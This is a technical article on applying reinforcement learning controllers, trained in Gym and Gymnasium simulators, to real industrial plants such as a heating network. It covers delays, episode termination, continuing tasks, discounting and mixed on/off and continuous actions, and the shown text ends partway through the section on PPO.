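# Reinforcement learning controllers from simulated benchmarks to real plants: what fails, and how to use them safely

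## Reinforcement learning, control systems and the Gym interface

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions. The program receives a numerical score after each action and shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores in the long run. Control engineers work on a closely related problem. They choose the inputs of a physical system, which they call the plant, so that it behaves as its owner wants. Heating networks, distillation columns and robot arms are all plants.

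Reinforcement learning and control theory share mathematical roots in dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning developed within computer science, mostly on simulators, where an algorithm can make millions of attempts, often with no stability or safety constraint, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Control theory developed within engineering, on real machinery, and its researchers have usually put stability ahead of optimality. A controller that does well in a simulator therefore meets the reinforcement learning community's standard, a good benchmark score, but does not yet have the mathematical guarantee that control researchers expect.

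### States, rewards and policies

At each time step *t*, the plant is in a state $s_t$, a set of variables that describes everything about the plant that affects what happens next. For a tank of hot water, the state would be the temperature at every height. The learner picks an action $a_t$, the plant moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The learner chooses actions using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

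The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a transition law

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Control engineers more often write $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$, where *f* is a fixed function and $\eta_t$ is an external disturbance. Both forms describe the same kind of system, and the difference is mostly one of habit. Engineers try to derive *f* from physics, while many learning algorithms need only sampled transitions.

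The learner does not maximise the next reward but the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much weight future rewards receive. Small changes in it have large effects. With one decision every three minutes, a reward one day ahead is 480 steps away. It keeps 0.8 per cent of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 62 per cent at $\gamma = 0.999$. Training with $\gamma = 0.99$ therefore gives almost no reward for storing heat tonight for tomorrow evening.

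To improve a policy, an algorithm has to judge an action by its late consequences as well as its immediate reward. It does this with a value function $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state *s* under policy $\pi$, and its companion for single actions:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $Q$ for some action exceeds $V$ for the state, the policy should choose that action more often. Many modern methods train two networks side by side on this principle, an "actor" that holds the policy and a "critic" that estimates $Q$ from experience. The estimate of a state's value therefore leans on the estimate for the state after it, and errors can travel along the chain.

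All this assumes that the learner receives the state, but on a plant it receives only sensor readings. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O$, so that the learner receives $o_t \sim O(s_t)$ in place of $s_t$. In a tall tank with three thermometers, for example, the observation is the three readings, while the state also includes the unmeasured temperatures between them.

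### How engineers run plants now

Most plants run without any learning. The workhorse is the PID loop, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It compares a measurement with its target, the setpoint, and computes the command to a valve or motor from the error $e(t)$ between them:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers can generally tune the three gains $K$ without a model of the process. They often arrange these loops in cascades, where the output of a slow loop is the setpoint of a faster one. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reported that such cascades still dominated process control.

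PID suits quantities that vary smoothly, but engineers write rules for equipment that switches on and off. A typical rule starts a boiler when the tank falls below 60 °C and stops it above 70 °C. The gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, keeps the boiler from rapidly switching on and off. Both PID loops and rules commonly run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads the sensors and sets the actuators in a fixed cycle. Larger sites have other systems too. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, also covers building automation systems, networks that connect remote field sites to a control centre, and safety instrumented systems, which are separate sensors and logic used only to bring the plant to a safe state.

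Supervisory control sits above the loops and chooses the setpoints and on/off states that the lower controllers carry out. It may be a set of rules or an operator at a screen. According to the IEEE society, a significant economic gain usually requires a method that optimises the setpoints of the PID loops. The most successful such method so far is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller takes the latest measurements, uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of candidate action sequences over a fixed horizon, and finds the sequence that best meets its objective while satisfying the constraints. It applies only the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation.

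In a survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control, 91 per cent of respondents rated the current impact of PID as high, against 62 per cent for MPC (IFAC, 2018). When asked to guess five years ahead, 85 per cent gave MPC a high rating and 78 per cent gave PID one (IFAC, 2019). These are opinions from 2018, not a count of installed controllers, so they give only a rough idea of how far each method has spread, but the gap in current impact is wide. Research has also been slow to reach practice in fields other than machine learning. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) traces complaints about this in process control back to at least 1973.

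MPC and reinforcement learning can pursue the same objective, but MPC needs a model and solves an optimisation problem at each step. A reinforcement learning policy is usually trained beforehand and then only has to pass each observation through a network. The control formulation in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also includes separate constraints, $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$, where $x_k$ is the state and $u_k$ is the input. The basic Markov decision process does not. The paper's comparison of methods lists model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the dynamics, as needing very little prior knowledge, and describes its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

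A learned controller can operate at different levels of this hierarchy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that works at the supervisory level of a high-temperature heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has two combined heat and power units, a condensing boiler and thermal storage. Every 180 seconds, the policy overwrites the decisions of the rule-based controller on the PLC, while the local logic continues to sequence pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, which has an upper limit of 85 °C, the PLC returns control to the rule-based controller until the temperature is back in range.

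Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, work one level below the setpoint. In the hotels they study, a proportional-integral loop, tuned once when the system went into service, normally drives each chilled-water valve. Their policy instead proposes a valve position every five minutes. So far it has run only "in shadow", meaning that the software logs its proposals but never executes them. Control at this level is riskier because a bad valve position affects the water directly, without the working temperature loop that a bad setpoint would still pass through.

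### Gym and Gymnasium

Since 2016, most researchers have trained reinforcement learning algorithms on software with the Gym interface. OpenAI released Gym that year as a free Python toolkit containing a collection of tasks that share one set of commands. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, call each task an environment, which receives actions and returns observations and rewards. They standardised only the environment so that people could write learning algorithms in whatever style they liked.

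Two commands do nearly all the work. In the current version the loop looks like this:

```
obs, info = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = policy(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    done = terminated or truncated
```

`reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags, and a dictionary of diagnostic information. One flag indicates whether the episode ended on its own, and the other whether an outside limit, such as a time limit, cut it off. Each environment also has an observation space and an action space, which define the form of valid observations and actions, for instance "four real numbers" or "one of two choices".

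The commands map closely onto the mathematics. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain that `reset` draws a state from an initial distribution $\mu$ and returns an observation of it, while `step` draws the next state from the transition law and returns a new observation with the reward. They add that the simulation advances only when `step` is called.

Brockman and colleagues built Gym around episodes, each of which starts from a randomly drawn state and runs to a terminal state. The goal is to reach a high total reward per episode in as few episodes as possible. The first release offered Atari games, Go on a small board, simulated robots and a set of textbook problems, including CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. Control courses also rely on textbook problems, and Samad and colleagues name the inverted pendulum and the stirred tank reactor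 as the usual test beds. Brockman and colleagues mention real machines only in their closing list of future directions, where they hope to connect the interface to robotic hardware "eventually".

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the launch, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 the company handed the code to a group of volunteers who had written a similar library for tasks with several learners. That group became the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, and in October 2022 it released Gymnasium as Gym's successor. Existing users could switch by changing one line of code. Gym's documentation carries a notice that it will get no more updates or fixes, while Gymnasium is still updated. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.0 in October 2024, which ended a long series of changes to the core interface, and version 1.3 in April 2026.

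The shared interface made it much easier to test and compare algorithms. If ten groups each write an algorithm and twenty others each build a task, testing every algorithm on every task takes two hundred pieces of connecting code without a standard and thirty with one. Libraries of ready-made algorithms such as Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL work with any environment that follows the standard. Environments also have version numbers, so if the behaviour of CartPole-v0 changes, the new task becomes CartPole-v1 and researchers don't accidentally compare scores from two different problems. A program can also run many copies of an environment at once to collect experience faster. When the Farama Foundation (2022) announced Gymnasium, it counted more than 43 million installations of Gym and 32,000 GitHub projects that used it.

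The same announcement conceded that reinforcement learning was "rarely used in application". It blamed the tools more than the algorithms, saying that the known successes had mostly required teams of more than fifteen specialists. This explanation seems only partly right. Better tools reduce the work of building an environment and training a policy in it, but they don't resolve most of the difficulties that Lademann and colleagues list from their heating network: what the sensors miss, how to frame the actions, how to weigh cost against a reliable heat supply, and how closely the simulator matches the building.

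### The running example: a heating plant

An invented plant, a simpler relative of the one in Darmstadt, will serve for worked examples. Two gas boilers heat a storage tank, and a building draws hot water from the tank. Each boiler has an on/off switch and a setpoint between 55 and 80 °C for the water it delivers. The tank must never exceed 85 °C. A supervisory controller makes one decision every three minutes, and a PLC below it looks after burners, pumps and valves. An action therefore has four parts,

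$$a_t = (b_1, T_1, b_2, T_2), \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad T_i \in [55, 80]\ \text{°C},$$

where $b_i$ switches boiler *i* and $T_i$ is its setpoint. The observation holds the tank temperature at three heights, the heat the building is drawing, and whether each boiler is running. The reward is minus the cost of the gas burned in the last three minutes, with a further deduction if the water leaving the tank is too cold for the building.

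Suppose one turn of the loop starts at six in the morning, when the top of the tank reads 62.0 °C. The policy returns (1, 72, 0, 60), which means boiler 1 on with a setpoint of 72 °C and boiler 2 off. The PLC lights the burner. Three minutes later, the top of the tank reads 62.4 °C and the boiler has used 40 cents' worth of gas. The water is warm enough, so the reward is −0.40.

The controller makes 480 such decisions a day. At that rate, a training run of a million decisions, which is modest for reinforcement learning, would take 5.7 years. This is the most obvious reason to train in a simulator first. The same plant is easy to write as a Gymnasium environment. `reset` fills the tank with water at a random temperature, and `step` computes three minutes of heat flow.

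In that form, the loop relies on several assumptions that hold in the program but not in a real boiler room. It assumes that the plant's state does not change while the policy computes its action, and that someone can return the plant to a starting state whenever an episode ends. The learning algorithm must be able to handle whatever combination of on/off and continuous controls the plant requires. Every observation must arrive complete and on time, and mean what it meant in training. The reward must cover everything the operator cares about, and overheating a tank must do nothing worse than lower the reward. The simulator's transition law must also match the real plant's, both now and years later.

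## Time, delay and the missing reset button

A Gymnasium simulation advances only when a program calls `step`, so a simulated tank stays at the same temperature whether the policy takes a millisecond or an hour to choose its next action. Physical systems operate in continuous time and do not pause for decisions, as De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer controlling a boiler room therefore also has to choose how finely to divide that time.

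### What happens while the policy computes

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) splits the delay on a real system into the time to observe the state, the time to compute an action and the time to apply it. The state can change during each of these.

Suppose a slow building network delays the heating plant's readings by six minutes, or two decision steps. Boiler 1 is running, and the top of the tank is warming by 0.4 °C every three minutes. The policy should stop the boiler when the top of the tank reaches 70 °C.

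| Time | Top of tank | Reading received | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 70.0 °C | 69.2 °C | stay on |
| 7:03 | 70.4 °C | 69.6 °C | stay on |
| 7:06 | 70.8 °C | 70.0 °C | switch off |

The policy acts as it learned to, but six minutes late. An error of 0.8 °C is harmless in a large tank, but the error would be 16 °C on equipment that heats twenty times as fast. Computing time hardly matters here, since a small network needs only milliseconds of the 180 seconds available, but it can be the main source of delay on a fast robot with a large network.

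Something must also control the plant until the next command arrives. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) compares the two kinds of loop. In the synchronous one, the environment advances only after the policy has produced an action. In the real-time one, it advances at a fixed interval and applies a null action if the policy has not finished. On the heating plant, the PLC does the equivalent by holding the last command. If a new command fails to arrive at 7:06, the burner stays lit and the tank gains another 0.4 °C.

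### Real-time regret

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, worked out how much reward all this can cost. They measure regret, the reward lost over a time $\tau$ compared with a policy that acts optimally at every step of the environment, and prove that it splits into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}}(\tau) = \Delta_{\text{learn}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau).$$

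Learning regret is the reward lost to exploration and early mistakes, and it also occurs in ordinary simulators. Its worst-case lower bound grows only with the square root of time, so the average loss per hour can shrink toward zero.

Inaction regret comes from the steps on which the default behaviour runs in place of the policy. Let $\bar\tau_M$ be the average time between steps of the environment and $\bar\tau_I$ the average time between the policy's actions. In the worst case,

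$$\Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) \in \Theta\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\tau_I} \cdot \frac{\bar\tau_I - \bar\tau_M}{\bar\tau_M}\right).$$

The first fraction is the number of actions the policy takes, and the second is the number of steps it misses between one action and the next. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, a network that needs 100 milliseconds per action misses five of every six frames. This loss grows in proportion to time, and training cannot remove it.

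Delay regret arises because each action rests on an old state. With $\tau_\theta$ for the network's computing time and $\tau_M$ for the length of a single step,

$$\Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau) \in \Omega\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\tau_I} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[1 - p_{\text{minimax}}^{\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_M \rceil}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{minimax}}$ measures how predictable the environment is. Each state and action has a most likely next state, and $p_{\text{minimax}}$ is the lowest probability of that next state across all states and actions. If $p_{\text{minimax}}$ is 0.99, the bracketed term is about 6 per cent for a delay of six frames and 45 per cent for sixty. The term is zero in a fully deterministic environment.

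These bounds assume that the default behaviour is always a poor choice. That is reasonable for Tetris, where doing nothing loses the game, but pessimistic for a heating plant whose PLC holds a sensible setpoint. Supervisory control probably loses much less to inaction than the maximum the formula gives.

Riemer and colleagues reduce inaction by running several copies of the network at staggered times. Six copies, each needing 100 milliseconds and starting a sixtieth of a second apart, supply an action for every frame. Every action still relies on a state 100 milliseconds old, so staggering removes the inaction but not the delay. One version makes each copy wait as long as the slowest computation so far, which keeps the actions evenly spaced. Another uses the average computing time and needs fewer copies, but its actions arrive less regularly.

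Tests of the method used console games running at normal speed. In Tetris, large networks that ran one computation at a time did no better than random play, while staggered networks with up to a billion parameters scored much higher. The Atari results fit the delay term well. Despite long delays, agents beat human scores in Krull, a fairly predictable game, but they struggled in Boxing, where the opponent moves randomly. The number of copies needed grew roughly in line with computing time, and each copy had its own processor core, which is a lot of hardware for a plant controller. The software must also change so that the environment runs in its own process, which Gym's interface does not provide for.

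Delay can also build up inside a single network. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, run all the layers at once, like stations on an assembly line. The network produces actions more often, but if each of *N* layers takes $\delta$ steps, an action still reflects an observation from $N\delta$ steps earlier. They add temporal skip connections, which carry new observations past some of the layers, so the newest one can affect the action after only $\delta$ steps, though with less processing. Older observations still pass through every layer.

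On the simulated robot Hopper, this design matched an undelayed agent at every layer speed tested. On HalfCheetah, a faster runner, it scored about 7,900, against 11,700 without delay. The delayed network reached only 7,600 even when trained to copy a policy that scored 11,000, so the limit seems to lie in how little processing the newest observation receives rather than in the learning algorithm. The experiments used fixed layer times and at most five layers, so they provide little evidence about deep networks on hardware whose speed varies.

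Another approach is to let a fast policy act while a slower planner runs in the background. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) pairs a reflex policy that needs about two milliseconds with a planner that searches for up to four frames. A small network sets the length of each search. Across five games, this did better than any fixed planning time. Supervisory control already has a similar structure, with a PLC reacting every cycle beneath a slower decision-maker.

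### Why delay breaks the Markov property

A standard learning algorithm assumes that its input contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption fails when observations are delayed by $\Delta$ steps, because the policy receives $o_t = s_{t-\Delta}$. When the reading of 69.6 °C arrives at 7:03, the tank is at 70.4 °C if the boiler has run since 6:57, but it might be at 69.2 °C if the policy switched the boiler off then and the building has been drawing heat. The policy receives the same reading in both cases, even though they require different actions.

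Delay also makes training harder. The effect of an action depends on the actions taken since the sensor reading was taken, and training keeps changing the policy that chose them. As Anokin and colleagues explain, the environment's rules then appear to change as the policy improves, even if the physics stays fixed.

For a known, fixed delay the standard remedy is to add the missing actions to the input:

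$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

On the heating plant, the input $x_t$ consists of the six-minute-old readings and the last two commands. The next input will contain the state at $t-1$, which depends only on the older state and the action taken in it, both already in $x_t$. Its other entries are commands the policy has already issued or is issuing now. Predicting the next input therefore requires no earlier information, so $x_t$ has the Markov property if the original state had it. With three thermometers in a tall tank, the original state has it only approximately. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) applies the same idea to robot policies, after finding that an existing fine-tuning method fails when it ignores the delay.

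Adding past commands to the policy's input does not recover the information lost to the delay. If everyone in the building turns on a hot tap at 7:01, the policy's input will not show it until 7:07. The input also grows with the length of the delay. The heating plant has six observed values and four action values, so a two-step delay makes 14 inputs and a one-hour delay makes 86. Even if the boilers had only on/off switches, there could be about a trillion ($4^{20}$) different sequences of commands in an hour. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, warns that longer histories can slow learning for this reason, and describes recurrent networks, which carry a learned summary of the past, as an alternative that has other training difficulties.

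Random delays are harder to handle than fixed ones. If a reading may be one, two or four steps old, the controller cannot determine which commands it already reflects. Timestamps solve this for sensors, but not for commands whose arrival no device confirms. Where the plant allows it, an easy improvement is to hold every message until a fixed maximum delay has passed. The information is then older on average, but the delay is constant, so the simple remedy for fixed delays works again.

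### Termination and truncation

An episode can end on its own (termination), after which no further reward is possible, or a time limit can cut it off (truncation) when more reward could have followed. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that would crash just after the finish line. If the episode terminates at the line, the crash doesn't affect the total reward, but if it is only truncated there, the controller should drive as though the race continued.

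The distinction matters because learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from the value of the next one. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give the correct target for a task without a natural time limit, which in code is:

```
target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * value(next_obs)
```

Truncation does not appear in it. The loop in the previous section combined both flags into `done`, which is correct for deciding when to call `reset` but not for computing a value.

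The size of the error is easy to work out on the heating plant. Suppose that gas costs 0.40 per step and $\gamma = 0.999$. The correct value of every state is $-0.40/(1-0.999) = -400$. Now let the simulator cut each episode after one day, or 480 steps, and wrongly report a termination. The observation contains no clock, so the cut-off looks like a 1-in-480 chance of ending at any step. The estimated value becomes

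$$\frac{-0.40}{1 - 0.999 \times \frac{479}{480}} \approx -130.$$

The effective planning horizon, roughly the span over which future rewards still count, falls from 50 hours to 16. If an engineer chose $\gamma = 0.999$ so that the policy would store heat for the following evening, one wrong flag removes most of that benefit.

Genuine terminations also need care. The plant's rewards are zero or negative, and a terminal state has a value of zero, which is higher than the value of any future that involves burning gas. If the simulator ends the episode whenever rapid switching trips a boiler, and applies no large penalty, the highest-scoring policy is to trip a boiler as soon as possible.

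Handling time limits correctly brings large gains. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the right targets it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours.

### A plant that never stops

A heating plant in service has no terminal state, so `terminated` could stay false for years. Truncation also fits poorly, because in Gymnasium `reset` follows every truncation. An engineer can divide the data into days and use the correct target at each boundary, but cannot reset the water in a real tank to a random temperature every midnight. Researchers call this kind of problem a continuing task, meaning one unbroken stream of experience in which all the rewards count.

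Removing resets can make learning much harder. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) removed all resets from five simulated robot tasks and trained four common algorithms for three million steps per run. On three of the tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding rare random resets greatly improved the final results, because some robots had become stuck in poor positions and a reset moved them out. The swimming robot had a different problem. One of its angles drifted without limit, so the algorithm kept receiving values it had never encountered. Wrapping the angle into a single turn, which changes nothing physical, recovered much of the lost performance.

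Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found a similar problem in a simple robot arm, which often stopped moving or stayed against a joint limit. They addressed this by making the policy more random whenever its performance stalled, which also worked on a real robot, but few plant operators would accept that remedy. It may be less necessary for a storage tank than for an arm, because the building draws heat every day and the tank keeps passing through warm and cool states. However, a policy can still learn from a severe cold spell only when one occurs.

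### Discounted and average reward

An operator who pays an annual gas bill cares about the average cost. For a continuing task, the matching objective is the average reward

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[r_t],$$

which gives a saving next month the same weight as a saving today. Most deep learning algorithms maximise a discounted return instead, and with $\gamma$ close to 1 the two objectives largely agree. The difficulty is numerical. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a known decomposition of the discounted value:

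$$V^\pi(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde{v}_\pi(s) + e(s).$$

The first term is the same for every state. The second, the differential value, measures how much better or worse a state is than average. The error $e(s)$ vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Only the differences in value between states are useful for choosing actions. On the heating plant, the shared term is −400. If a full tank is worth 2 more than an empty one, the network must learn to output about −399 for the full tank and −401 for the empty one, and an error of half a per cent is as large as the difference between them.

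This is a problem for slow plants, which need a high $\gamma$. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 0.99 to 0.999, performance fell on most of their tasks. Naik and colleagues subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, so that the values to learn become roughly +1 and −1. Wan and colleagues found that this helped or did no harm on nearly all tasks, though the average gains overstate the typical benefit. For soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, the mean gain was 158 per cent, but one task accounted for almost all of it, and the change was below 10 per cent on thirteen of the fifteen robot tasks. The method takes little effort to try, but $\gamma$ still needs tuning.

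### Choosing the control interval

Very short intervals between decisions can ruin learning, even though they let the policy react sooner. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) showed that two standard algorithms collapse as the time step shrinks.

Part of the trouble is that $\gamma$ applies per step. If the heating plant's controller acts every ten seconds instead of every three minutes and keeps $\gamma = 0.999$, its horizon falls from 50 hours to under three. To preserve the horizon, $\gamma$ must become $0.999^{1/18}$, or about 0.99994, and the cost per step must be divided by 18.

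That correction leaves a deeper problem. Tallec and colleagues prove that

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(\delta t),$$

so the difference between a good and a bad action shrinks with the time step $\delta t$. Suppose that running a boiler at the wrong moment for three minutes wastes 0.09. For ten seconds it wastes 0.005, while the value of the state is still around −400. The critic has to detect the smaller number inside the larger one. Their solution is to learn the difference separately, divided by $\delta t$ so that it keeps a usable size.

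Long intervals between decisions also have drawbacks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) reports an experiment that lengthened the interval from 32 to 128 milliseconds. The paper's own controller, which plans a stretch of movement with each decision, lost little performance, while the others lost more. Three minutes looks about right for the heating plant, because the tank temperature changes by a measurable 0.4 °C in that time and the PLC already handles anything faster.

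### The sample budget

Ten million steps, an ordinary amount for simulated training, would take the heating plant 57 years. Wan and colleagues made ten runs of three million steps for every setting, and each run would take the plant 17 years.

Training in simulation usually involves running hundreds of copies of the simulator at once. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) note that there is often only one instance of a real system. They list nine obstacles to practical use, starting with learning from limited samples and then delay. They also mention industrial systems whose control intervals run to hours; at one decision an hour, ten million steps would take over 1,100 years.

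Making decisions more often produces more data but little new information. With ten-second decisions, the heating plant would reach ten million steps in 3.2 years, but most steps would be nearly identical to those just before and after them, and the data would still cover only three or four winters. Logs from the existing controller can add some experience, but only of situations that controller produced. At one decision every three minutes, training on the plant itself for a six-month heating season provides about 87,000 decisions, less than one per cent of the ten million.

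## Actions that mix switches with continuous settings

Every three minutes, the heating plant's policy must output two on/off choices and two temperatures. Many reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn to do this without modification, because they produce either a choice from a list or a set of continuous numbers, but not both. Kuhnle, Schaarschmidt and colleagues ran into this limit in *LIFT* (2018) when they tried to use reinforcement learning to tune databases and other computer systems.

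### LIFT and TensorForce

The libraries they examined, including OpenAI Baselines, were tightly coupled to simulation environments such as Gym. The code typically read the simulator's description of its actions and built a matching output layer, for discrete or continuous actions but not both in the same step. Anyone who needed both had to rewrite substantial parts of the library. Some of the code also altered data in undocumented ways. For example, one implementation smoothed observations with a moving average and clipped rewards.

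Hidden steps like these could do real damage on a plant. Suppose a library smooths the temperature by adding 90 per cent of the old average to 10 per cent of each new reading. If the tank warms steadily by 0.4 °C per step, the smoothed temperature lags by nine steps, or 27 minutes, so it is 3.6 °C too low. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would leave an ordinary gas cost of 0.40 unchanged but cut the deduction for cold water from 20 to 1.

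Kuhnle and colleagues wrote their own library, TensorForce. The user declares the type and shape of every input and action, and the library builds a network to match. In one example in the paper, the network takes ten measurements and returns a ten-way choice and a yes/no decision in the same step. Preprocessing is optional and visible in the configuration. The core has only two commands. `act` requests an action for a given state, and `observe` passes back the reward. The user's program decides when to call them, so LIFT, the software layer above TensorForce, can wait for monitoring data to arrive and then respond. A plant controller works in much the same way, whereas Gym's loop is designed for a learning program that drives the environment.

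The main test was database indexing. An index is a lookup structure that speeds up queries but takes up memory, and a compound index covers several fields. For each query, the controller chose an index of up to three fields, and its reward fell as query time and index size grew. It chose fields by their position in the query, for instance "ascending, on the second field this query mentions", with seven options for each of the three places in the index. The output layer therefore stays the same when the database gains a field. Having one output for every possible index would have required about 3,000 outputs for a database of ten fields.

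The controller first learned to imitate a simple rule that indexes every field in each query, then continued training on a live database. For 20 queries on about 10 million film records, the live stage took about 18 hours, 98 per cent of it spent waiting for the database. Mean query time was then 57 per cent below the rule's and 62 per cent below a human expert's, though the expert had only one attempt. The indexes were also a quarter smaller than the rule's. When Kuhnle and colleagues repeated the exercise on newly generated sets of queries, the speed advantage over the rule nearly vanished (0.50 seconds against 0.51), but the indexes were 57 per cent smaller, so the saving in memory looks more dependable than the gain in speed.

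In a second study, the controller set the number of processor cores for each stage of a data-processing system, with two to four minutes between decisions. It scored 3 per cent higher than settings tuned by hand, but a controller trained without the imitation stage had not found a good strategy after a day and a half. The actions in both studies were whole numbers. TensorForce could represent actions that combine switches with continuous settings, but the paper contains no evidence about how well it learned to choose them.

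The library, whose developers later spelled its name Tensorforce, is meant to provide algorithms that are "agnostic to the type and structure" of their inputs and outputs. Kuhnle (2020) admitted in the slides *Tensorforce* that users found it hard to extend the library beyond what it already supported and that almost every upgrade of the underlying TensorFlow software broke something. The project's description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, now opens with a notice that the library is "not maintained any longer".

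### What the libraries accept in 2026

Gymnasium has no trouble describing the heating plant's actions:

```
Dict(
    switches=MultiBinary(2),
    setpoints=Box(low=55, high=80, shape=(2,)),
)
```

`MultiBinary` holds the two switches and `Box` holds the two temperatures. `Dict` and its close relative `Tuple` are what Towers and colleagues call product types: a valid action contains one element from every part. They also describe `OneOf`, a sum type, which contains an element from just one of its parts. It suits the plant slightly better, since a boiler that is off needs no setpoint:

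```
boiler = OneOf([Discrete(1), Box(low=55, high=80, shape=(1,))])
Tuple([boiler, boiler])
```

The table in Stable-Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* shows that no algorithm in the library accepts an action space that mixes switches with continuous settings. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes continuous actions, a single discrete choice, several discrete choices or a row of switches, but not a combination of these. Soft actor-critic (SAC) takes only continuous actions, and the deep Q-network (DQN) takes only a single discrete choice. The compatibility checker in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker* warns that the library does not currently support `Dict` and `Tuple` action spaces, and advises the user to flatten the action with a wrapper, a small program that translates between the policy and the environment.

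RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, accepts more kinds of action space, but its documentation is easy to misread. Ray's *Algorithms* page marks both PPO and SAC as suitable for continuous and for discrete actions, but does not say whether they accept both at once. In the Ray forum post *Mixed Action Space*, a user reports running the library's own nested-action example with SAC in version 2.51 and getting an unsupported-space error. An automated reply said that SAC accepts only one type at a time and suggested PPO.

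Of the three libraries, TorchRL, part of the PyTorch project, has the clearest documentation on mixed actions. PyTorch's *ProbabilisticActor* describes a policy that draws each part of an action from its own probability distribution, and its sample code combines three continuous values with a choice among four options. The user still has to choose a training method that works with such a policy, which for some methods raises mathematical as well as programming problems.

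### Why some algorithms refuse mixed actions

DQN is a form of Q-learning, which trains its estimate of $Q$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The network computes one output per action, and the algorithm picks the largest. A continuous setpoint has infinitely many values, so the network can't compute an output for each one. The heating plant has four on/off patterns, and for the pattern with both boilers running, the algorithm would have to search a two-dimensional range of setpoints for every sample in every training update.

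SAC was designed for continuous actions. Its policy network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution for each setpoint and draws a value from it. To improve the policy, SAC follows the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, which shows whether a slightly higher setpoint would have been better. A switch is only on or off, so it has no slightly higher setting. A wrapper can represent the switch as a continuous number and round the result, so that anything above 0.5 means "on". With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the boiler then comes on 69 per cent of the time. But the true value of $Q$ is constant on either side of 0.5 and jumps at 0.5, so its slope doesn't show SAC which way to move the number.

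PPO needs neither a maximum nor a slope. It tries an action, compares the outcome with what the critic expected, and makes the action more or less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. All it requires is the log-probability of the whole action. For switch positions *d* and continuous settings *c*, the ordinary rule for joint probabilities supplies it:

$$\log \pi(d, c \mid s) = \log \pi(d \mid s) + \log \pi(c \mid s, d).$$

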